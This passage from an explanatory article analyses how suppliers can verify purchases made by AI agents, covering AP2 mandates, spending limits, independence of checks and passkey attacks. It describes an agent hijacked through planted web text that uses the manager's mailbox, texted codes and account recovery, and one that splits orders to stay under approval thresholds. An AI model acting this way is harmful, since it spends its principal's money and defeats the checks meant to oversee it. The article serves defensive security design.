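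The contributions are public. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides an approval into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the money, and the payment network and the "credential provider" check it. The credential provider is the service, such as a digital wallet, that releases the means of payment.

If the manager is present, the supplier signs the finished basket of goods, and the manager then approves that exact basket. If the manager is absent, they approve "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase, and the checkers compare these with the limits. A supplier that can't tell whether an order is within the limits can refuse the open mandate and ask the manager to approve the purchase directly.

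AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The manager must therefore approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software without a language model. This addresses the display problem, as long as the supplier has reason to trust whoever runs the screen.

A valid AP2 mandate may have the signature of the agent's provider instead of the manager's. AP2 has two models for signing. In one, the person signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer. In the other, the agent's provider obtains the person's consent and signs with its own key, so a supplier that accepts the mandate is trusting the provider's account of what happened on the screen. AP2 mentions a passkey only as a possible further model.

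Verifiable Intent is a format for the evidence. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how the parties create and share a person's instructions, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove them. The format links the person to a cryptographic key, records the limits and lets each party see only the parts it needs. A merchant might see the goods while the card issuer sees the amount. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

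The three designs treat the agent's hardware differently:

- *Agent Authenticator* requires evidence about how well the hardware protects the agent's key. But level 0 allows software keys, so attested hardware is compulsory only if the mandate or the supplier sets a higher minimum.
- AP2 sets no such requirement for the agent's key. It suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, and leaves merchants to decide separately whether they will deal only with trusted agents.
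- Verifiable Intent, in Kaushik's account, often anchors the person's key in a device. That account mentions no hardware requirement for the agent, which leaves open whether the draft has one.

AP2's approach is reasonable for payments. If the limits are enforced, a bank may not care which model or machine chose the chairs. But a supplier can't tell from an AP2 mandate whether the approved agent acted, because any program that can use the agent's key can close the mandate.

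### Two orders under a 5,000-euro limit

Suppose the manager signs a mandate allowing the agent to spend up to 5,000 euros on furniture in December. The agent orders 40 chairs for 4,800 euros, which leaves 200 euros. A week later it orders five more chairs for 600 euros.

| Order | Amount | Limit of 5,000 euros per payment | Limit of 5,000 euros in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chairs | 4,800 euros | Passes | Passes, with 4,800 euros spent |
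| 5 chairs | 600 euros | Passes | Fails, because the total would be 5,400 euros |

AP2 has a constraint for each kind of limit. An "amount range" applies to one payment. A "budget" applies to the sum, and works together with a constraint that lets the agent use the same payment mandate more than once. The rule for the budget is:

new amount + sum of earlier amounts ≤ budget

Software that handles both has to be careful with units. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, although its own example gives a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't state whether the budget is in cents or whole units. A program that misread a budget of 500,000 cents as 500,000 euros would let the agent spend a hundred times its budget.

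Neither limit would stop a hijacked agent from ordering 40 chairs instead of four, but AP2's checkout mandate can also fix the product and the quantity.

The total also can't be stored in the signed mandate, because the mandate doesn't change between orders. When the agent presents it for the second order, every signature on it is still valid, so someone has to keep a separate record of the first 4,800 euros.

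If the agent may buy from only one supplier, that supplier can add up its own orders. But if the agent buys the five extra chairs from a competitor, each supplier sees one order below 5,000 euros and has no reason to object. Someone who sees every payment under the mandate therefore has to keep the running total. In AP2 this is the credential provider, or the payment network if it also checks mandates. Both must check a payment against every limit in the payment mandate, and AP2 requires the amount of each approved payment to be added to the total. If the mandate allows cards from two providers, each may see only part of the spending, so the manager should name a single card or account.

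The agent can't be trusted to keep the running total, because a hijacked agent could ignore it. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to sign a second purchase while an earlier one under the same mandate is unresolved. But AP2 also treats agents as potential attackers, so a credential provider would be unwise to rely on them to follow this rule. If two orders that are each within the limit but together exceed it arrive at the same moment, both will pass if the provider checks each against a running total of zero. The provider therefore has to check the limit and add the new amount to the total in a single step, before it releases any payment. AP2 allows providers to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to.

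*Agent Authenticator* describes no cumulative spending limit. Its counter shows how many statements the key has signed, not their value in euros. The signing program handles every order that uses the agent's keys, so it could keep a running total, but that total would be kept on the purchasing company's own machine. If the company buys on invoice, with no payment provider involved, an independent identity provider might be better placed to keep the total. The design already lets suppliers delegate some policy checks to such a provider.

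Delegation between agents makes a spending total harder to enforce. In *Agent Authenticator*, an agent may pass a task to another agent only under a mandate that covers no services or actions beyond its own and expires no later. If the first agent gives two others a limit of 5,000 euros each, neither limit exceeds the original, yet together the two agents could spend 10,000 euros. To prevent this, whoever tracks the total has to count both agents' orders against the mandate that the manager signed. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

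## When one attacker controls several of the checks

For a single order, the supplier could ask for a login, a signature from the agent's key, an attestation quote from its server, an entry in the company's log and a mandate signed by the manager. These five checks are safer than one only if an attacker who gets past the first still has to work to get past the others.

### What makes two checks independent

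Two checks are independent if defeating one doesn't help an attacker defeat the other. In terms of effort:

cost of defeating both = cost of defeating A + cost of defeating B once A has fallen

A thief who learns the manager's memorised password still has to find the security key kept in a drawer. But if the password and the one-time codes are both on the manager's laptop, a thief who breaks into it for one can take the other with almost no extra effort. NIST considers it essential that nobody can use one factor to obtain a factor of a different kind. For example, a password must not be enough to get a new list of one-time codes.

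Some invented figures show how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a check fails, and c the chance of a shared cause that defeats both checks at once, such as malware on a machine they both depend on. Then:

both fail = c + (p − c)² / (1 − c)

The first term covers failures from the shared cause. The second covers cases where that cause is absent and each check fails for its own reasons. If each check fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.01% of the time. If a shared cause accounts for half of each check's failures, c is 0.5% and both fail about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

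| Share of each check's failures due to a common cause | Both checks fail | Compared with independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 times as often |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 times as often |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 times as often |
| All | 1% | 100 times as often |

Adding a third check that the same cause also defeats barely helps. In the 50% case, it lowers the chance that all the checks fail from 0.5025% to 0.5000%. An independent third check that also fails 1% of the time lowers that chance to 0.005%.

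These averages also understate the danger in any particular case, because an attacker who can defeat one check can often defeat others. Once malware is on the manager's laptop, every check that depends only on the laptop is likely to fail. The supplier therefore has to consider which checks each kind of attacker can defeat.

| Attacker | Checks that fall together | Checks that survive |
|---|---|---|
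| Malware on the manager's computer | Passwords, open sessions, codes that arrive there, use of keys held there, whatever the screen shows | Approval on a separate phone; the quote from the agent's server; spending limits kept elsewhere |
| A hijacked agent with the manager's email, messages and password manager | Passwords, emailed and texted codes, account recovery, passkeys in the password manager | A security key that needs a touch; approval on a device the agent can't reach; spending limits kept elsewhere |
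| An operator that runs the agent, its log and its verifier | The log, the verifier's result, the reference values, and the quote if the operator also owns the machine | The supplier's order book; the payment provider's running total; a quote from a data centre that the supplier checks itself |
| A cloud host with physical custody | The quote, the agent's keys, its traffic, logs on the server, the host's own statement of where the server is | The manager's signature on a mandate or an order; spending limits and records kept elsewhere |

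### Malware and Google's synced passkeys

Malware on the manager's laptop can read a password as the manager types it and can use any session that is already open. A passkey should resist malware better because hardware protects its private key. A passkey that also requires a fingerprint counts as two factors: possession of the device and a check on the person. In August 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published *Pass the Passkey*, which described how a single piece of malware could defeat both factors.

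The researchers studied passkeys that Google Password Manager syncs between a person's devices, as used by Chrome on Windows computers with a TPM. An isolated service in Google's cloud uses the passkeys' private keys. To request a sign-in from this service, the computer signs with other keys that its own hardware protects. An identity key shows which computer sent the request, and a verification key is meant to work only after the person has used a fingerprint or PIN.

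All the attacks require malware already on the computer, although it doesn't need administrator rights. In the first, the malware obtained valid sign-ins without any action from the user. Even when the website required a fingerprint or PIN, Google's service returned a valid signature with the "user verified" flag unset, so the website had to check the flag to block the sign-in. GitHub refused the sign-in. eBay required verification but didn't check the flag properly, so it let the researchers in. eBay fixed this after they reported it. The researchers found the same fault in other services, which they don't name. Many more websites list verification only as a preference, which also leaves them open to this attack.

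NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a service to treat a login with an unset flag as single-factor. By that standard, eBay accepted a single-factor login after asking for two factors.

Checking the flag doesn't stop the second attack. Google's service accepted a newly registered verification key without proof that it came from secure hardware, so the researchers could register their own. They could then sign in from a different computer, with the flag set, to any site where the victim had a synced passkey. An attacker needed only control of the infected computer to obtain a factor that stands for the person's fingerprint or PIN. NIST's rule about factors is meant to prevent this.

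In the third attack, the researchers copied the master key that protects all of a person's synced passkeys, including any created later. Removing the infected computer from the account, or registering it again, ends the access gained in the second attack but not in the third, because Google had no way to replace or revoke the master key.

Google told the researchers that its cloud service is mainly meant to make passkeys' private keys hard to steal. This reasonably answers the first attack, which uses the keys without stealing them, but not the third. Google has stopped Chrome from writing the master key to its logs, but when Unit 42 published its study, the key still sometimes reached the computer's memory. On 4 August, TechRadar's *Experts reveal Google Password Manager can be hijacked* reported that Google had made some fixes but had not commented on the findings or confirmed that it had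 dealt with all of them.

Unit 42 recommends that password managers demand proof of secure hardware for each new key, keep the master key off the computer, and ask for more evidence before they trust a device again. The furniture supplier can't make these changes, though it can require user verification and check the flag, which stops only the first attack. Other companies use similar cloud services for passkeys, but the researchers tested only Google's and didn't establish whether the others have the same flaws.

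### An agent with its user's accounts

The second attacker in the table doesn't need malware. Suppose the manager wants the agent to handle purchases without interruptions and gives it access to a mailbox, text messages and a password manager. To log in to the supplier's website, the agent enters a password from the password manager and a code the website sends by text. The supplier records a two-factor login, although one program supplied both factors.

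If an attacker hijacks the agent through text planted on a web page, they can use everything the agent can use without stealing a password or intercepting a code. With access to the mailbox, they can also use account recovery and may be able to replace authentication factors that the agent didn't have at first.

Criminals already use one factor to create another. TechRadar's *This new malware can use Google passkeys* describes a tool sold on Russian forums that tricks people into revealing a login and then secretly adds a passkey the attacker controls, which lets the attacker get in even after the victim resets the password. After a hijacking, the manager should therefore withdraw the agent's access and review the passkeys and devices listed on each account.

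The agent's other accounts don't help it pass a check it can't operate, such as a security key that somebody has to touch. The manager can also give the agent its own account with limited rights, so that nobody has to share the manager's authentication factors.

### How the rules on separate factors treat such an agent

NIST's current authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, are written for US government systems, but private companies can choose to follow them. They define three authentication assurance levels (AALs). *Authentication Assurance Levels* requires two distinct factors at AAL2. At AAL3, the user must also have a private key that can't leave its hardware and must respond to each login request.

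| NIST rule | Applies at | An agent with the manager's email, messages and password manager |
|---|---|---|
| Two distinct factors | AAL2 and AAL3 | Appears to comply, with a password and a texted code |
| Codes must travel over a separate channel | Wherever a service sends codes to a device | Defeats the purpose, because the agent reads both channels |
| No codes by email as a login factor | All levels | An emailed code doesn't count |
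| The user responds to each login request | Recommended at AAL2, required at AAL3 | May respond itself, unless the request needs a physical action |
| A key that can't leave its hardware | AAL3 | Synced passkeys don't qualify; a separate security key does |

NIST's rule on channels allows both to end on the same device, provided that the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent that reads a code from a text message and enters it on a website passes information between the channels without the user taking part. If setting up the agent counted as participation, as the manager could argue, the rule would protect very little. In either case, the supplier's server can't detect how the code got from one channel to the other.

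AAL3 would rule out the passkeys in Unit 42's study because it doesn't allow synced passkeys. It would also stop the agent from logging in by itself if the key needs a touch. But once the manager has logged in, the agent can use the session. At AAL3, NIST requires a new login after at most 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes without activity, though an agent that clicks every ten minutes would never reach the 15-minute limit.

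NIST's assurance levels are meant to protect against the theft of credentials, not against users who willingly share them, and NIST notes that few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. The passage is about people, but the same point applies to a manager who gives an agent access to a password manager. A supplier can't determine from a higher assurance level alone whether a person or an agent is present.

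The EU applies a similar principle to payments. Its Payment Services Directive of 2015 defined strong customer authentication as using two or more elements from knowledge, possession and inherence (something the user is). The elements must be independent, so that a breach of one doesn't compromise the others. A 2018 regulation added that if a payment depends on a phone or another multi-purpose device, the payment provider must reduce the risk that someone has compromised that device. For online payments, the provider must also make sure that the payer knows the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee.

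If an agent holds the password and can also read the phone's messages, the setup would have trouble meeting the EU's test of independence, since anyone who hijacks the agent gets both. Under the rule on amounts, a code for a payment of 480 euros won't authorise one of 4,800, which helps if the manager reads the message. But if the agent reads the message and enters the code, the code matches the payment and the manager never sees the amount. The rules also concern payments and payment accounts, so they wouldn't cover an order that the company places now and pays for later by invoice.

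### An operator that checks itself

Suppose the purchasing company sends the supplier a log entry, a passing result from a verifier and confirmation that the order is within the mandate. If the company runs the log, the verifier and the software that checks mandates, these three documents count as only one statement from the company, because it could alter all of them from the same administrator account.

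Which evidence is still useful depends on what the company is lying about. If it denies placing an order, the manager's signature from an attested passkey is strong evidence that it's lying. The supplier can also produce its own copy of the order, with the signature made by the agent's key. But if the company wants to hide that it used a cheaper model, the manager's signature doesn't help, because the manager doesn't know which model ran either. The supplier would need an attestation quote that it checks itself, from a machine the company can't open.

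A company can also collude with its manager, who might sign a false statement about who chose the chairs. According to NIST, authentication can do virtually nothing about a user who deliberately cooperates with an attacker. The signature would still commit the company to the purchase, which may be all the supplier needs to get paid.

### A cloud host that holds the machine

A cloud host with physical custody of the server has no access to the manager's phone or the supplier's records, but much of the evidence about the agent comes from machines in its building. TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to an Intel server can extract its attestation key. On AMD's EPYC Milan, control of the host's software and firmware is enough to forge attestation reports.

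With such an attack, the host could falsify the evidence about both the software and the model. It might also obtain the agent's signing key, if the agent keeps it in the virtual machine's memory or in a virtual TPM that the host provides. A second signature confirming that the server is in the host's data centre helps against someone who uses a stolen key in another building, but not against the host, which makes that signature too.

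The manager's mandate limits the damage a dishonest host could do. If the mandate allows 5,000 euros in total and an independent payment provider tracks the spending, the host could spend at most what remains of that amount. It couldn't sign a new mandate or approval, because those need the manager's passkey.

### Approval on a separate device

Approval on the manager's phone, as in the *Agent Authenticator* design, helps against malware on the laptop, a hijacked agent and a dishonest host. Spending limits kept elsewhere cap the loss from all three, but phone approval can also stop a false order that falls within the limit.

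The display is as important as the separate key. NIST recommends hardware that requires a physical action as a defence against compromised computers, but it also lists malware that directs a login to a service the user didn't intend. A manager who touches a security key plugged into an infected laptop can't be sure what the touch approves. A phone can show "40 chairs, 4,800 euros", but this helps only if the phone computes the hash from the order on its screen instead of accepting one from the laptop.

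The phone is an independent check only if the agent can't operate it and the laptop can't control its screen. Its passkey should also be device-bound, because the laptop may be able to use a synced one.

Even with a separate device, some people will approve requests without reading them. NIST used to accept a method in which the user compared a code on two screens and tapped "approve", but withdrew it because people approved without comparing the codes, and attackers sent so many requests that someone might approve one to make the requests stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other. It also recommends limiting notifications and sets a ten-minute limit on each request.

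Copying a code shows that the manager took part in the login, but not that they noticed the number of chairs. If a manager reads one request in five, a false order has an 80% chance of getting past this check. A supplier could ask the manager to type the total, which is harder to do without looking at it. That might help, but NIST doesn't ask for it, and it would need testing on real approvers.

People are also likely to check each approval request more carefully if they get fewer of them. The company could require approval only for orders above 1,000 euros, but a hijacked agent could then split the 40 chairs into five orders of eight, at 960 euros each, and no request would reach the phone. The company therefore also needs to limit total spending.

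### A verifier the operator does not run

If the supplier runs its own verifier, or chooses an independent one, the purchasing company can no longer turn a failed check into a pass. This is a good defence against an operator that secretly changes its agent after an audit.

The verifier still needs reference values from an auditor or from public code, not from the purchasing company. A small furniture supplier is unlikely to arrange this for every customer, so it would probably hire a verification service. The service's mistakes would then affect every supplier that uses it, and a service that relies on the purchasing company for income has a reason to be lenient.

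An outside verifier doesn't help against a quote forged with a stolen key. The signature is valid, so every honest verifier will accept it if none of them knows about the theft. The cloud host is also a poor choice of verifier because it already has custody of the machine.

### Outside witnesses for the log

A log is harder to rewrite if other organisations hold evidence of its earlier state. *Agent Authenticator* sends the log's latest hash to each service the agent uses and registers these hashes at intervals with a transparency service, which issues receipts. The signing program also sends a regular signed message showing that it is still running. An administrator can stop the program, but this leaves a gap that others can prove. The paper therefore describes the log as tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

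The company can still rewrite entries made since the last report. If an outsider last received a hash at noon, the company can't change the morning's entries without detection, but it could rewrite what happened at 12:20 until the next hash goes out. More frequent reports shorten this period. Somebody also has to compare the hashes with the log, because a supplier that only stores them won't discover any changes.

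Witnesses can't tell whether an entry was true when the program wrote it. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, modified software sealed false records into a valid chain, and an outside witness would have received the correct hash of those false records. A witness with its own records of events provides better evidence. The payment provider and the supplier can each compare the log with their own records, but neither can see what the agent did elsewhere.

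### Hardware from different makers

Requiring evidence from two chip makers guards against a stolen key or a design flaw at one of them. Apple does this for parts of its Private Cloud Compute service. A supplier could likewise ask for attestation quotes from a processor and a separate TPM, each certified by a different company.

But the two pieces of evidence must be independent. In TEE.fail, NVIDIA's GPU reports depended on Intel's quotes. Hardware from different makers can also share weaknesses. DDRop affected both Intel and AMD servers because it attacks the connection to memory, and any maker can use the Trusted Computing Group's published sample TPM code, so a flaw in that code could affect several makers' TPMs. Google's passkey service had protected hardware at both ends, a TPM in the computer and an isolated environment in the cloud, but the cloud service accepted a new key without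 checking where it came from.

Chips from different makers in the same server also share a location and an owner, so a dishonest technician, or an operator who keeps the server in its own office, can reach both. For the 4,800-euro order, a second brand of chip in the same machine would probably help the supplier less than an approval on the manager's phone, which is outside the data centre and beyond the cloud host's control.
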